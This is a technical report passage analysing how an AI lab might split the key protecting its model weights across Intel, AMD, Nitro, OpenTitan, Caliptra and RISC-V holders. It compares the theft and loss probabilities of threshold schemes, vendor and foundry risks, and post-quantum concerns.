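Ventana, founded in 2018, designed RISC-V server processors as chiplets, small chips that a customer can combine with its own in one package. The second generation, Veyron V2, was supposed to ship in 2025, according to CRN Asia's *Qualcomm acquires RISC-V chip designer Ventana to boost CPU efforts*. Qualcomm bought the company that December. Qualcomm (2025) said that Ventana's engineers would contribute to both its RISC-V work and Oryon, its Arm-compatible processor line.

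The C1000, the first server processor in Qualcomm's new Dragonfly line, uses Oryon cores, so it isn't a successor to Veyron. Qualcomm (2026) expects to start producing it in the second half of 2028, with Meta as a customer. A RISC-V server processor may follow. In *Qualcomm Snapdragon Thread*, a forum user called Hesperax quotes Qualcomm's management as saying it has added one to its roadmap alongside Oryon, but the quotation doesn't include a date.

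The loss of Rivos probably matters more for key shares. Rivos helped write CoVE, published the reference version of CoVE's security manager and finished a root of trust based on OpenTitan. No other company appears to have assembled as many of the parts a confidential RISC-V server needs.

Meta had signed an agreement to buy Rivos by early October 2025, according to its lawyers, Latham & Watkins (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that a Meta vice president planned to use Rivos's expertise for Meta's own AI accelerators. Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin (2026), in *Meta’s Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset*, write that Meta wanted only the accelerator and graphics team but paid more than $2.5 billion for the whole company because the founders refused to sell part of it.

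Meta then cancelled Olympus, the chip that would have used Rivos's graphics technology, and laid off around 30% of the Rivos engineers who had joined. Ma and colleagues report that Phoebe, a new project with Rivos technology, is due to tape out in 2028, though some people at Meta believe the company could cancel it too. Even if Meta finishes Phoebe, other labs may not be able to buy it.

Chips and Cheese reports that a third effort, Condor Computing, is also shutting down. A year earlier, Andes Technology (2025), a supplier of RISC-V cores, had described Condor as its US center for high-performance designs.

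These changes are a risk for anyone who stores a key share on a RISC-V server, because the holder will need firmware fixes for as long as the lab uses the key, and a company that has dropped the product may not supply them. SiFive and Tenstorrent look safer. SiFive raised $400 million in 2026, and Tenstorrent raised $1.5 billion that October, at a valuation of $6.2 billion according to Wheatley. A lab could still insist on the right to build and sign its own firmware in case the vendor stops supplying fixes.

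### Isolation on the SiFive and Tenstorrent chips

The P870-D has an isolation system called WorldGuard, according to ServerNews. WorldGuard divides a chip into "worlds". Each memory request from a processor core or device carries the number of the sender's world, and checking circuits block requests that break the rules. A lab could put its release program in one world, and Linux and the network card in another. The network card then couldn't copy the key share from memory, as a network card probably could on the board IBM used for ACE.

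This depends on the boot firmware, which has to set the rules correctly and keep Linux from changing them. A key-share holder elsewhere also needs evidence that the firmware has done so. WorldGuard doesn't produce that evidence, and neither SiFive's announcement nor its product page, *BigSky SF-2U870*, lists a root of trust that could produce it.

The product page doesn't mention memory encryption either. If BigSky's memory is unencrypted, someone with a probe could read a key share from it, as they could with Keystone. BigSky would then be weaker in this respect than the Intel and AMD machines it is supposed to supplement.

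Tenstorrent's *Unlock Your Architecture* advertises a "TrustZone-equivalent security solution" for Ascalon. Arm's TrustZone divides a processor into a normal side and a secure side. A small release program could run on the secure side, where Linux could not access it. But TrustZone was designed to protect a device's own trusted software, whereas CoVE separates many customers' virtual machines from each other and from their host. Tenstorrent also lists side-channel protections but does not describe them in its announcement.

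The V100 is the only candidate that contains cores with public RTL, so outsiders can test the XiangShan design for flaws before they buy the chip. A lab might want to run its release program on the six XiangShan cores and leave the other 40 to ordinary software. That would protect against some flaws in the X100, such as errors that corrupt a program's own results, but not against a flaw like GhostWrite, because a faulty core that can write anywhere in memory can also change the program on the open cores.

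### Factories and export rules

TSMC makes both BigSky's processor and AMD's server processors, so a lab with one key share on BigSky and another on an AMD machine depends on the same foundry for both. Intel makes the main parts of its Xeon server processors in its own factories, so a lab that paired BigSky with an Intel machine would depend less on a single foundry.

A shared foundry is usually a weaker common cause of failure than a shared core design. An accidental flaw in the P870-D won't appear in an AMD processor just because TSMC makes both, and a saboteur would have to alter two unrelated designs without either customer noticing. The shared foundry matters most if the lab fears that a government, or a group with similar resources, could gain control of all of TSMC's production.

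Companies that license Ascalon have more choice of foundry. Tenstorrent's company introduction lists TSMC, Samsung, GlobalFoundries and Japan's Rapidus as foundry partners, and the company's performance figures for Ascalon are for a Samsung process. Making a chip at another foundry costs far too much to do just for a few key-share holders, but a company that was designing its own server processor anyway could do it.

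The RISC-V instruction set is public, but governments can use export rules to restrict the chips, the design tools and access to foundries. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying SOPHGO after a chip it had made for the company turned up in a Huawei AI processor. SOPHGO denied doing business with Huawei. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put SOPHGO on its Entity List, so companies need a license to send it goods or technology covered by US export rules.

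The listing doesn't by itself forbid a US lab from buying a SOPHGO machine, but it does make the machine hard to maintain. For example, returning a faulty board from the United States would count as an export to a listed company. SOPHGO may also have trouble getting its next chip made on an advanced process. Such lists change, so a lab should check every supplier in the chain when it orders, including the company that designed the cores.

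Tenstorrent is trying to sell on both sides of the US-China divide. It advertises Ascalon's "full export compliance", reports strong interest from China and has released what it calls the global version first. In its announcement, the company doesn't explain whether other versions will differ. A lab that compares results from two Ascalon chips should check that both contain the same version of the core.

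Whether adding a Chinese chip as a holder makes the key safer depends on which attacker the lab is worried about. US companies and courts have little power over Chinese chips, so in a 2-of-3 scheme, a court order or a theft at a US vendor wouldn't expose the share on a Chinese machine. But if the lab's main worry is theft by the Chinese government, such a machine may give that government an easier route to one of the two shares it needs.

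### Renting instead of buying

A lab could also rent a RISC-V machine, but it would then need attestation, because the cloud company has the hardware and the lab can't inspect it or enrol it in person. Scaleway's RISC-V machines use T-Head's C910. Even if Scaleway offered attestation on them, it would mean little, because GhostWrite lets a program change the monitor after the machine has measured it.

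Tenstorrent's hardware is easier to find. Wheatley reports that the data-center company Equinix offers Tenstorrent's Galaxy AI servers to businesses, and Sacra's *Tenstorrent's Developer Acquisition Ladder* describes on-demand access through the cloud company Koyeb. An ordinary login to a rented accelerator gives a lab no protection against the provider, so before sending a key share or weights to such a machine, the lab should have the provider show signed evidence from that server and should trace it back to a manufacturer's key.

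### Holding a key share

Holding a key share takes so little memory that most of BigSky's 256 GB would go unused. Tests of Keystone and ACE indicate that a four-core development board is fast enough for this job.

A server processor can be a disadvantage. The P870-D starts up to six instructions at a time and executes them out of order, according to Burke, so a lab would have to consider Spectre-style attacks. The lab could reduce the risk by running nothing else on the machine, but then it would have no reason to pay for 32 cores.

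BigSky has some features that the small boards lack. Its IOMMU and WorldGuard could keep devices from accessing the key share. RVA23 also requires hardware support for virtual machines and a timer for them, which ACE had to emulate on the P550 board. Porting ACE to BigSky might therefore be easier than the original work. A lab would still have to add a root of trust that can check the boot code, store the attestation key and prevent rollbacks.

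An OpenTitan chip could fill that role if the board lets it control the processor's boot flash. But a lab with an OpenTitan chip can already store a share on it without the server. The server would add a second processor design and room for a more complicated release program, but, as with Keystone, the chip and the server wouldn't count as independent holders. Most labs would gain too little from the server to justify the extra work.

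As of late 2026, a modest RISC-V machine is suitable for an experiment with a test key. For a real key, it makes sense only if the lab can keep the machine in a locked room and build and maintain the missing parts. A lab could also run the release program on such a machine without an enclave and rely on physical security and a minimal operating system. This setup may still be useful because flaws specific to Intel or AMD processors wouldn't affect it, but the lab's administrators could read the key share.

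### Running a model with a RISC-V host

SiFive has shown that CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its graphics chips, runs on the RISC-V server BigSky. This is part of what a RISC-V machine needs to run large models, and it lets the server act as a head node, the computer that prepares work for the graphics chips and collects the results. Burke reports that at least three RVA23 processors are in NVIDIA's laboratories, up from none a year earlier.

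The demonstration concerns compatibility. SiFive's announcement doesn't mention confidential computing, and the difference is important for a share holder. On an Intel or AMD server, the weights reach a confidential GPU in roughly these steps:

1. The GPU's driver runs inside a confidential virtual machine. It agrees on a session key with the GPU and checks the GPU's signed evidence.
2. The share holders check the evidence from the virtual machine and the GPU, and release their shares.
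3. The virtual machine rebuilds the weights key, decrypts the weights and encrypts them again under the session key.
4. The GPU decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

On BigSky, the driver would run in ordinary Linux. Even if the GPU accepted the session, the operator could read the session key and the decrypted weights from the host's memory. The GPU's evidence would still be genuine, so a share holder that checked only the GPU would release its share to an unprotected machine.

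NVIDIA's requirements for RISC-V hosts don't close this gap. According to Burke, they consist of RVA23, the server platform standard, and about two pages of additions, mainly on how devices share data over PCIe. 钛媒体's *一步一个脚印，RISC-V落地生根* argues that the server platform standard removed the main standards barrier to RISC-V in data centers. That may be true for ordinary workloads, but protected ones also need CoVE and its companion for devices, both still drafts.

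BigSky is also too small for the largest models. Chips and Cheese gives a limit of 450 watts for a graphics card. NVIDIA's H100 NVL fits within that limit and has 94 GB of memory. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would need at least 11 of these cards for the weights alone. With one card per server, the lab would need at least 11 BigSky machines, connected by a network of at most 25 gigabits (about 3 gigabytes) a second. Running the model this way would be very slow, and the lab would have to protect the traffic between the machines.

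SiFive plans to solve the speed problem in future systems with NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies' processors connect directly to NVIDIA's graphics chips. Burke points out that such a processor must contain NVIDIA's interconnect. The draft CoVE rules for devices don't cover this connection, so it would need separate protection.

### Accelerators that contain RISC-V cores

An accelerator could also protect itself without trusting any part of the host. It would have its own root of trust, check its firmware at startup and attest directly to the share holders, who would encrypt their shares to it. The accelerator would then rebuild the key and decrypt the weights in its own memory. The host would schedule the work and pass on encrypted data. Researchers have built similar prototypes, though not with RISC-V accelerators from the companies discussed here.

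Tenstorrent is the most obvious candidate. Companies already use its Galaxy servers for AI work, and Sacra reports that prices start at $110,000. XPU.pub describes Tenstorrent's Tensix Neo accelerator as a group of small RISC-V cores with circuits for vector and matrix calculations. But the isolation Tenstorrent advertises is a feature of its Ascalon processor, not of Tensix. A lab would need documents showing that Tensix can prove its identity and firmware, keep the host out of its memory and encrypt its links to other accelerators. Customers can connect many cards to pool their memory, so one unprotected link could expose part of a model.

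The host may not be a RISC-V machine. TweakTown's *Tenstorrent launches new Wormhole high-performance AI chip using RISC-V architecture* reports that an earlier Tenstorrent workstation had an AMD EPYC processor. If the weights pass through such a host unencrypted, only AMD's protection keeps the operator from reading them, no matter how open the accelerator's software is. A lab that also keeps a key share in an AMD enclave would then depend on AMD to protect both the weights and the share.

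Many closed accelerators also contain RISC-V cores. For years, NVIDIA has used small ones in its graphics chips to manage power, security and other internal tasks. NVIDIA designs these cores and signs their critical firmware, and customers can't replace that firmware or inspect the circuits. RISC-V's open instruction set therefore gives a lab no more insight into these chips than a private one would.

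### When better hardware might arrive

Tenstorrent aims to release a faster core, Callandor, in 2027, according to XPU.pub. NextSilicon plans volume production of a server processor based on its Arbel core in the first quarter of 2028, according to ServerNews' *NextSilicon готовит 128-ядерные серверные RISC-V-процессоры для ИИ и НРС* (2026). The company originally designed Arbel as a host for its own AI accelerators. These release plans do not commit either company to supporting CoVE.

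SiFive announced the P870-D in August 2024 and had it in a development server two years later. If RISC-V International ratifies the specification for supervisor domains in spring 2027, and a company then takes two years to go from a new core to a development server, the first such servers with the final version would appear around spring 2029. A company could save time by designing to a late draft, if the specification changed little afterward. It would still have to get accelerators, drivers and cloud software to work with the new protection before anyone could use it for a frontier model.

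## Adding an open trust anchor to a set of key-share holders: a worked design

Suppose a lab splits the key to its model weights into three shares and stores one each in proprietary enclaves on Intel hardware, AMD hardware and Amazon's Nitro system. Any two shares are enough to rebuild the key. The lab is considering adding a fourth holder with an open-source design, such as an OpenTitan chip in a locked room. Whether this makes theft harder depends on how many shares the lab then requires to rebuild the key and on what the new holder has in common with the existing ones.

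### The chance of theft

Assume that an attacker has a 5% chance of getting the share from each enclave before the lab can respond, and that the three chances are independent. Nobody has good data on this, so the 5% and the other inputs are only illustrative. The attacker gets the key with two shares or with all three:

- Exactly two shares: 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.7125%
- All three shares: 0.05³ = 0.0125%

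The total is 0.725%, or about 0.73%.

Now the lab adds a fourth holder with the same 5% risk. If two shares are still enough, the attacker has six possible pairs to aim for instead of three:

6 × 0.05² × 0.95² + 4 × 0.05³ × 0.95 + 0.05⁴ = 1.40%

The extra holder has almost doubled the risk. If the lab also raises the threshold to three, the attacker needs one more share than before:

4 × 0.05³ × 0.95 + 0.05⁴ = 0.048%

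That is a fifteenth of the original risk.

The newcomer may well be weaker than the enclaves, since the lab has to write its release firmware and few people have attacked the chip. If q is the newcomer's chance of compromise, the formulas are:

- 2-of-4: 0.725% + 13.54% × q
- 3-of-4: 0.0125% + 0.7125% × q

Here 13.54% is the chance that the attacker has exactly one enclave share, and 0.7125% is the chance of exactly two. With q at 20%, the chance of theft is 3.4% under 2-of-4 and 0.16% under 3-of-4. Even if the new holder gave its share to anyone who asked, the 3-of-4 figure would be 0.725%, the same as for 2-of-3 without the new holder. Adding an independent holder therefore can't make theft easier as long as the lab also raises the threshold by one. If the threshold stays the same, the addition can't reduce the risk of theft.

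### The chance of losing the key

A higher threshold also makes it easier to lose the key by accident. The last column of the table assumes that each device has a 2% chance of failing permanently, again independently of the others.

| Scheme | Attacker gets the key | Lab loses the key |
|---|---|---|
| Three enclaves, 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.12% |
| Three enclaves, 3-of-3 | 0.013% | 5.9% |
| Independent fourth holder (5%), 2-of-4 | 1.40% | 0.003% |
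| Independent fourth holder (5%), 3-of-4 | 0.048% | 0.23% |
| Weaker fourth holder (20%), 2-of-4 | 3.4% | 0.003% |
| Weaker fourth holder (20%), 3-of-4 | 0.16% | 0.23% |
| Caliptra in a chip that already holds a share, 2-of-4 | 5.2% | 0.08% |
| Caliptra in a chip that already holds a share, 3-of-4 | 0.49% | 2.0% |

The fourth holder lets the lab require three shares and still use the key if it loses one device. If the lab cared only about theft, it could require shares from all three enclaves and buy nothing.

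The last two rows show a newcomer that isn't independent. Suppose the lab lets Caliptra control a share in the same AMD processor whose enclave already holds one, and that a compromise of AMD, still at 5%, exposes both. With a threshold of two, that compromise is enough by itself. The attacker could also take both of the other enclaves:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05² = 5.2%

With a threshold of three, the attacker needs the AMD pair and at least one of the other two shares:

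0.05 × (1 − 0.95²) = 0.49%

This looks better than the original 0.73%, but little of the improvement comes from Caliptra. The two other enclaves can no longer rebuild the key without the AMD chip, so the key is lost if that chip fails. The lab would get the same result by storing two shares in the AMD enclave.

### Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-4

In Shamir's method, the shares of the 2-of-3 scheme are points on a line. The lab can easily calculate a fourth point on the same line for the OpenTitan chip, but this produces the 2-of-4 scheme, which is worse. Raising the threshold to three requires a new curve and four new shares.

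Any two of the old shares can also still be used to rebuild the key. The enclaves may have left encrypted copies of these shares in backups, which a thief could decrypt by attacking old firmware. It is safer to generate a new weights key, re-encrypt the weights with it and split it 3-of-4. This doesn't protect weights that someone has already copied encrypted under the old key, so the lab should make the change before copies of the encrypted weights spread to many data centers.

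### What the holders have in common

The 0.048% figure assumes that no single failure breaks two holders. The table lists the main places where a single failure could break both. A "Keystone machine" is a RISC-V board that the lab itself runs.

| Possible common cause | OpenTitan chip | Caliptra block | Keystone machine | Intel or AMD enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | lowRISC, Google and partners | AMD, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and contributors | Berkeley for the monitor; a chip company for the processor | Intel or AMD |
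| Shared RTL | Source of several Caliptra blocks | Adapts OpenTitan blocks; different processor core | Depends on the processor | Closed; future chips may contain Caliptra |
| Foundry | Not public | Same as the surrounding chip | Depends on the processor | Mainly Intel's own for Xeon; TSMC for AMD |
| Provisioning CA | Silicon Creator, then the lab if it enrols the chip itself | Chip vendor; the owner can add its own | None ready-made | Intel or AMD |
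| Firmware signer | Silicon Creator for ROM_EXT; the lab for the rest | Chip vendor and owner | Whoever controls the boot code, usually the lab | Intel or AMD |
| Operator | The lab | Whoever runs the server | The lab | Usually a cloud company |
| Signature algorithms for evidence | Elliptic curves | P-384 and ML-DSA-87 | Ed25519, an elliptic-curve scheme | Elliptic curves |

The OpenTitan chip has the least in common with the enclaves. The DDRop attack, for example, works on both Intel and AMD machines but can't reach a share stored inside the chip. Suppose there is a 2% chance of an attack that takes the Intel and AMD shares together, in addition to the separate 5% risk to each share. The chance that an attacker gets the key in the original 2-of-3 scheme then rises from 0.73% to 2.7%. In the 3-of-4 scheme with OpenTitan, it is 0.24%, because the attacker still needs a share from Amazon's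 hardware or the chip.

Google is a less obvious link between the holders. It is a leading contributor to OpenTitan, and if the lab rents its AMD machine from Google Cloud, Google also operates that holder. This doesn't give Google either share. But outsiders don't seem to know who signs ROM_EXT, the early boot code that could open a stored share, so a lab that worries about one company having influence over both holders should rent the AMD machine elsewhere.

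The lab appears in more of the table than any vendor because it signs the OpenTitan firmware and may also write the release program for every enclave. If one stolen administrator account can change the release rules on all four holders, using several vendors gives little protection against that theft. With a 1% chance of the theft, the 2-of-3 scheme has a 1.72% chance of failing and the 3-of-4 scheme has a 1.05% chance. The fourth holder then reduces the risk by about 40%, compared with more than 90% when the theft is left out. Before buying more hardware, a lab should give control of the holders to different people with separate accounts.

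### OpenTitan circuits inside Caliptra

OpenTitan and Caliptra are separate projects, but they share some RTL. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification*, Caliptra's built-in random-number generator reuses the core code of two blocks and changes only the interface that connects them to the rest of the chip. The blocks are the entropy source and CSRNG, which turns the entropy source's output into random numbers that an attacker can't predict. OpenTitan lists blocks with the same names and functions.

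Caliptra also adapts OpenTitan's controllers for the chip's life cycle and fuses. CHIPS Alliance (2025) described both as "enhanced from OpenTitan RTL" in the program for an October 2025 summit, which named speakers from lowRISC, Google and Microsoft. The two projects may share more code. A copy of CHIPS Alliance's repository overview has folders with OpenTitan's names for the AES and KMAC blocks, but matching names don't prove that the code is the same.

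A flaw in these blocks could affect a key share in two ways:

- **Random numbers.** If CSRNG's output were predictable, someone who had recorded an OpenTitan chip's reply could work out the one-time key that protects the share. On a Caliptra chip that generated its own device secret, the same flaw could let an attacker guess the secret and imitate the chip.
- **Life cycle.** If a faulty controller opened the debug functions without recording the change, an attacker might get at secrets in both chips.

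The shared blocks differ in practice. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) adds a way to authorize debugging on a chip already in production, and the hardware erases its working copies of the secrets when that happens. It also requires a signal on a physical pin before the chip will enter the returns state or permanently disable itself. A bug in the debug procedure would therefore affect only Caliptra. Each chip maker also supplies its own noise source and fuse memory, so a fault in either would not necessarily spread.

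Caliptra and OpenTitan differ in many of their most exposed parts. Caliptra's processor is VeeR EL2, while OpenTitan uses Ibex. Caliptra has dedicated circuits for elliptic curves, while OpenTitan runs programs on OTBN. Caliptra also derives its identity keys with HMAC instead of KMAC. A bug in Caliptra's boot ROM, such as the one that let altered firmware pass as genuine, would not be in OpenTitan's.

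Sharing also means that one team's tests can benefit both projects. CHIPS Alliance describes tests that used ot-sca, a set of tools from the OpenTitan project, to measure the power drawn by the circuit that computes AES-GCM's authentication tags. With masking off, 50,000 to 100,000 traces revealed leaks in most steps. After turning masking on, the team found no leaks in 10 million traces while the circuit processed the data that AES-GCM authenticates but doesn't encrypt. Some other steps still leaked, which CHIPS Alliance attributes to data that isn't secret or to the way the FPGA combines signals. Nobody has confirmed the FPGA explanation on a finished Caliptra chip.

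OpenTitan's *Life Cycle Controller Technical Specification* states that the first Earl Grey design contains the life-cycle controller. Any flaw in that version is permanent in the chips now on sale, even if Caliptra's developers fix their copy. The shared code is a reason to check both projects' bug lists, but it is a much smaller concern than the shared vendor when Caliptra sits inside an AMD processor.

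### When the mathematics is the common cause

The last row of the table became more important in December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws are mathematical, so better hardware can't repair them. The companies named no algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings don't affect the US post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA and ML-KEM. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027.

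Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to speed up the same change. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes advice from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing: "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography." This advice is a precaution and doesn't confirm which algorithms are weak. But a lab can't rule out that elliptic curves are among them, and all four kinds of hardware in the table use elliptic curves.

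The consequences would differ for each part of the scheme:

- Shamir's method would be unaffected, because it doesn't depend on any hard mathematical problem.
- An attacker who could forge elliptic-curve signatures could imitate an approved server and collect shares from every holder that accepts such signatures alone.
- An attacker who could break the elliptic-curve key exchange could decrypt recorded replies. Three recorded shares from the same edition would be enough to rebuild the key without touching any holder.
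- Partial decryption, in which each holder multiplies a curve point by its share, would be at greatest risk. The owner publishes the point P = sG, and an attacker who could calculate s from P wouldn't need any shares.

If the lab uses partial decryption, it should therefore keep P confidential for now, although every machine that encrypts a weights key needs P. Otherwise, the lab can release ordinary shares and accept the loss of control over later requests.

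The lab can use its threshold to protect against forged elliptic-curve signatures. In a 3-of-4 scheme, at most two holders should accept evidence that relies only on elliptic curves. One of them would be the first Earl Grey chip, which can't yet check ML-DSA. If the server has Caliptra, the release programs in at least two of the enclaves should also require Caliptra's ML-DSA signatures. An attacker who forged elliptic-curve signatures would then get at most two of the three shares needed.

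This works only partly as long as the evidence about the program in a confidential virtual machine relies on elliptic-curve cryptography. Caliptra's ML-DSA signature would prove that the server is genuine and started with approved firmware, but an attacker who already controlled such a server could still forge the evidence about the program. The enclaves can use ML-KEM to protect shares in transit. Earl Grey's firmware lacks it, so the lab would have to add it or connect the chip and server over a protected local connection.

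Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the ability to change algorithms as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm. OpenTitan makes changing algorithms easier because its owner can replace the release firmware without the manufacturer's approval. The owner of a closed enclave has to wait for the vendor to change the hardware's own signatures.

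### Proposals to mix secure hardware

The idea of splitting a secret across different secure hardware is older than these chips. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) starts with a company that stores shares with several cloud providers but administers all the machines itself, so a thief with the company's credentials can collect every share. Bringing in other organizations would solve this, but it is slow. Dauterman and colleagues report that Meta initially took months to add each new advertiser to a system that splits data between Meta and the advertiser.

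Their alternative lets outsiders check what a single company has set up. In outline:

1. The company runs each share holder on a different type of secure hardware. One holder may be an ordinary server of its own.
2. Each enclave contains a small fixed framework, which runs the company's program in a sandbox so that the program can't tamper with the framework.
3. When the company sends signed new code, the framework announces the code's hash before running it.
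4. Each enclave keeps a log of all hashes, to which it can only add entries.
5. Users compare the logs from the different enclaves. If at least one enclave is honest, a secret change to the code becomes visible.

In a lab, the security team or an outside auditor could make the comparison. A thief with the lab's signing key could still install a program that leaks shares, but the log would record it. Since the log reveals the theft without preventing it, a lab would want a delay between the announcement of new code and the moment that code can open a share.

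Dauterman and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro, where each holder uses its share to produce part of a signature. This took 10.2 milliseconds without protection, 14.9 in the sandbox, and 15.8 in the sandbox inside an enclave. Most of the added delay comes from the sandbox, and none of it would matter for releasing a weights key. But they ran the test on a single Amazon machine, so the results don't show how hard it is to maintain the system on several kinds of hardware.

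The design by Dauterman and colleagues also makes it more likely that one bug affects every holder, because users check that all holders run the same published code. They exclude bugs and backdoors from their threat model and suggest addressing them with different implementations or formal verification. A lab that writes separate release programs for OpenTitan and the enclaves would need to publish and check a separate hash for each.

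They also warn that there are few vendors of secure hardware, so a system with many holders has to use some types of hardware twice, and one exploit can then break several holders. They count Keystone and Sanctum among the designs that offer the necessary properties. Open designs could help most by adding types. Google mentions a second supplier of OpenTitan chips as a benefit of the open design, which would protect against shortages but wouldn't count as a new type.

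*TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a minimal, formally verified root of trust in the network card, where it works the same way with any maker's processor. A lab using it would not have to depend on Intel or AMD and would have only one small design to check. But a flaw in the card would affect every holder that used it, so it would make more sense to use such a card in only one holder.

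Flashbots, a company that uses enclaves to process cryptocurrency transactions, argues in *Zero Trust Execution Environments* that the enclaves on the market are not secure enough and that TPMs, secure elements and smart cards are more secure. This supports choosing a separate security chip over another enclave as the fourth holder. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* points out that such a chip still has to prove it is genuine.

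Signal's backup system, which Fang also helped design, is the best-known deployment of mixed hardware, but the three types it uses are all proprietary. No public deployment appears to use an OpenTitan chip, a Caliptra block or a RISC-V enclave to hold a share of a split key.

### Which attackers the fourth holder stops

The table compares the original three enclaves with a 3-of-4 scheme that adds an OpenTitan chip.

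| Attacker | Three enclaves, 2-of-3 | With OpenTitan, 3-of-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses one physical attack on both the Intel and AMD holders | Gets the key | Needs one more share |
| Takes over two enclave vendors | Gets the key | Needs one more share |
| Steals the OpenTitan chip and breaks it open | Not applicable | Needs two more shares |
| Forges evidence that all the holders accept | Gets the key | Gets the key |
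| Controls an account that can change every holder | Gets the key | Gets the key |
| Takes over the machine that splits the key | Gets the key | Gets the key |
| Reads the memory of a server running the model | Gets the weights | Gets the weights |
| Destroys two holders | The lab loses the key | The lab loses the key |

Stricter rules on the OpenTitan chip, such as requiring a person to press a button before each release, would not stop the forger in a 3-of-4 scheme, because the three enclaves can rebuild the key without the chip.

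The lab can instead make the chip's share compulsory. It picks a random number as long as the key, stores it on the chip, and combines it with the key by XOR, which flips each key bit where the number has a 1. It then splits the result 2-of-3 among the enclaves. Recovering the key requires the chip's number and two enclave shares. With the same inputs as before, the chance of theft is 5% × 0.725%, or 0.036%. If the chip's risk is 20% rather than 5%, the chance rises to 0.15%.

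Losing the chip now destroys the key, and the total chance of loss is 2.1%. A second OpenTitan chip holding the same number lowers this to 0.16%. The copy adds little risk from design flaws, because both chips would have the same flaws, but it gives a burglar a second place to break into. A lab that loads its models only a few times a month could accept the button and the second safe. A lab that restarts servers every hour would probably have to automate the release, and would then lose most of the protection against forged evidence.

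### After the key is rebuilt

All these figures describe the key while it is split. Once a server has rebuilt it, the inference enclave alone guards the weights. (For a large model, the enclave includes the accelerators.)

Suppose the inference enclave also has a 5% chance of compromise, independent of the holders. The weights stay secret only if both the enclave and the split key survive:

- With three holders, 2-of-3: 1 − 0.95 × 0.99275 = 5.7%
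- With four holders, 3-of-4: 1 − 0.95 × 0.99952 = 5.0%

Adding the fourth holder makes theft of the key fifteen times less likely, but it reduces the total risk to the weights by only about an eighth. Even with perfect holders, a 5% risk would remain. The real figure could be higher, because a lab may run the same model on hundreds of servers in several data centers, and an attacker needs to compromise only one of them.

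The split helps much more for weights that aren't in use, such as backups, copies on their way to a new data center, and models the lab has finished training but not released. These have no inference enclave to attack, so the full improvement from 0.73% to 0.048% applies.

The lab can also limit what a thief gains from breaking into an inference enclave by having the server erase the weights key as soon as it has decrypted the weights. A thief who finds the key has to smuggle out only 32 bytes and can then decrypt a stored copy of the weights elsewhere. Without the key, the thief has to copy the decrypted weights from the server. If the lab limits the server's outgoing traffic to 100 megabits a second, copying a terabyte takes at least 22 hours, which gives the lab time to notice. The limit has to be set in network equipment outside the server, because an attacker who controls the server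 could switch off a limit inside it.
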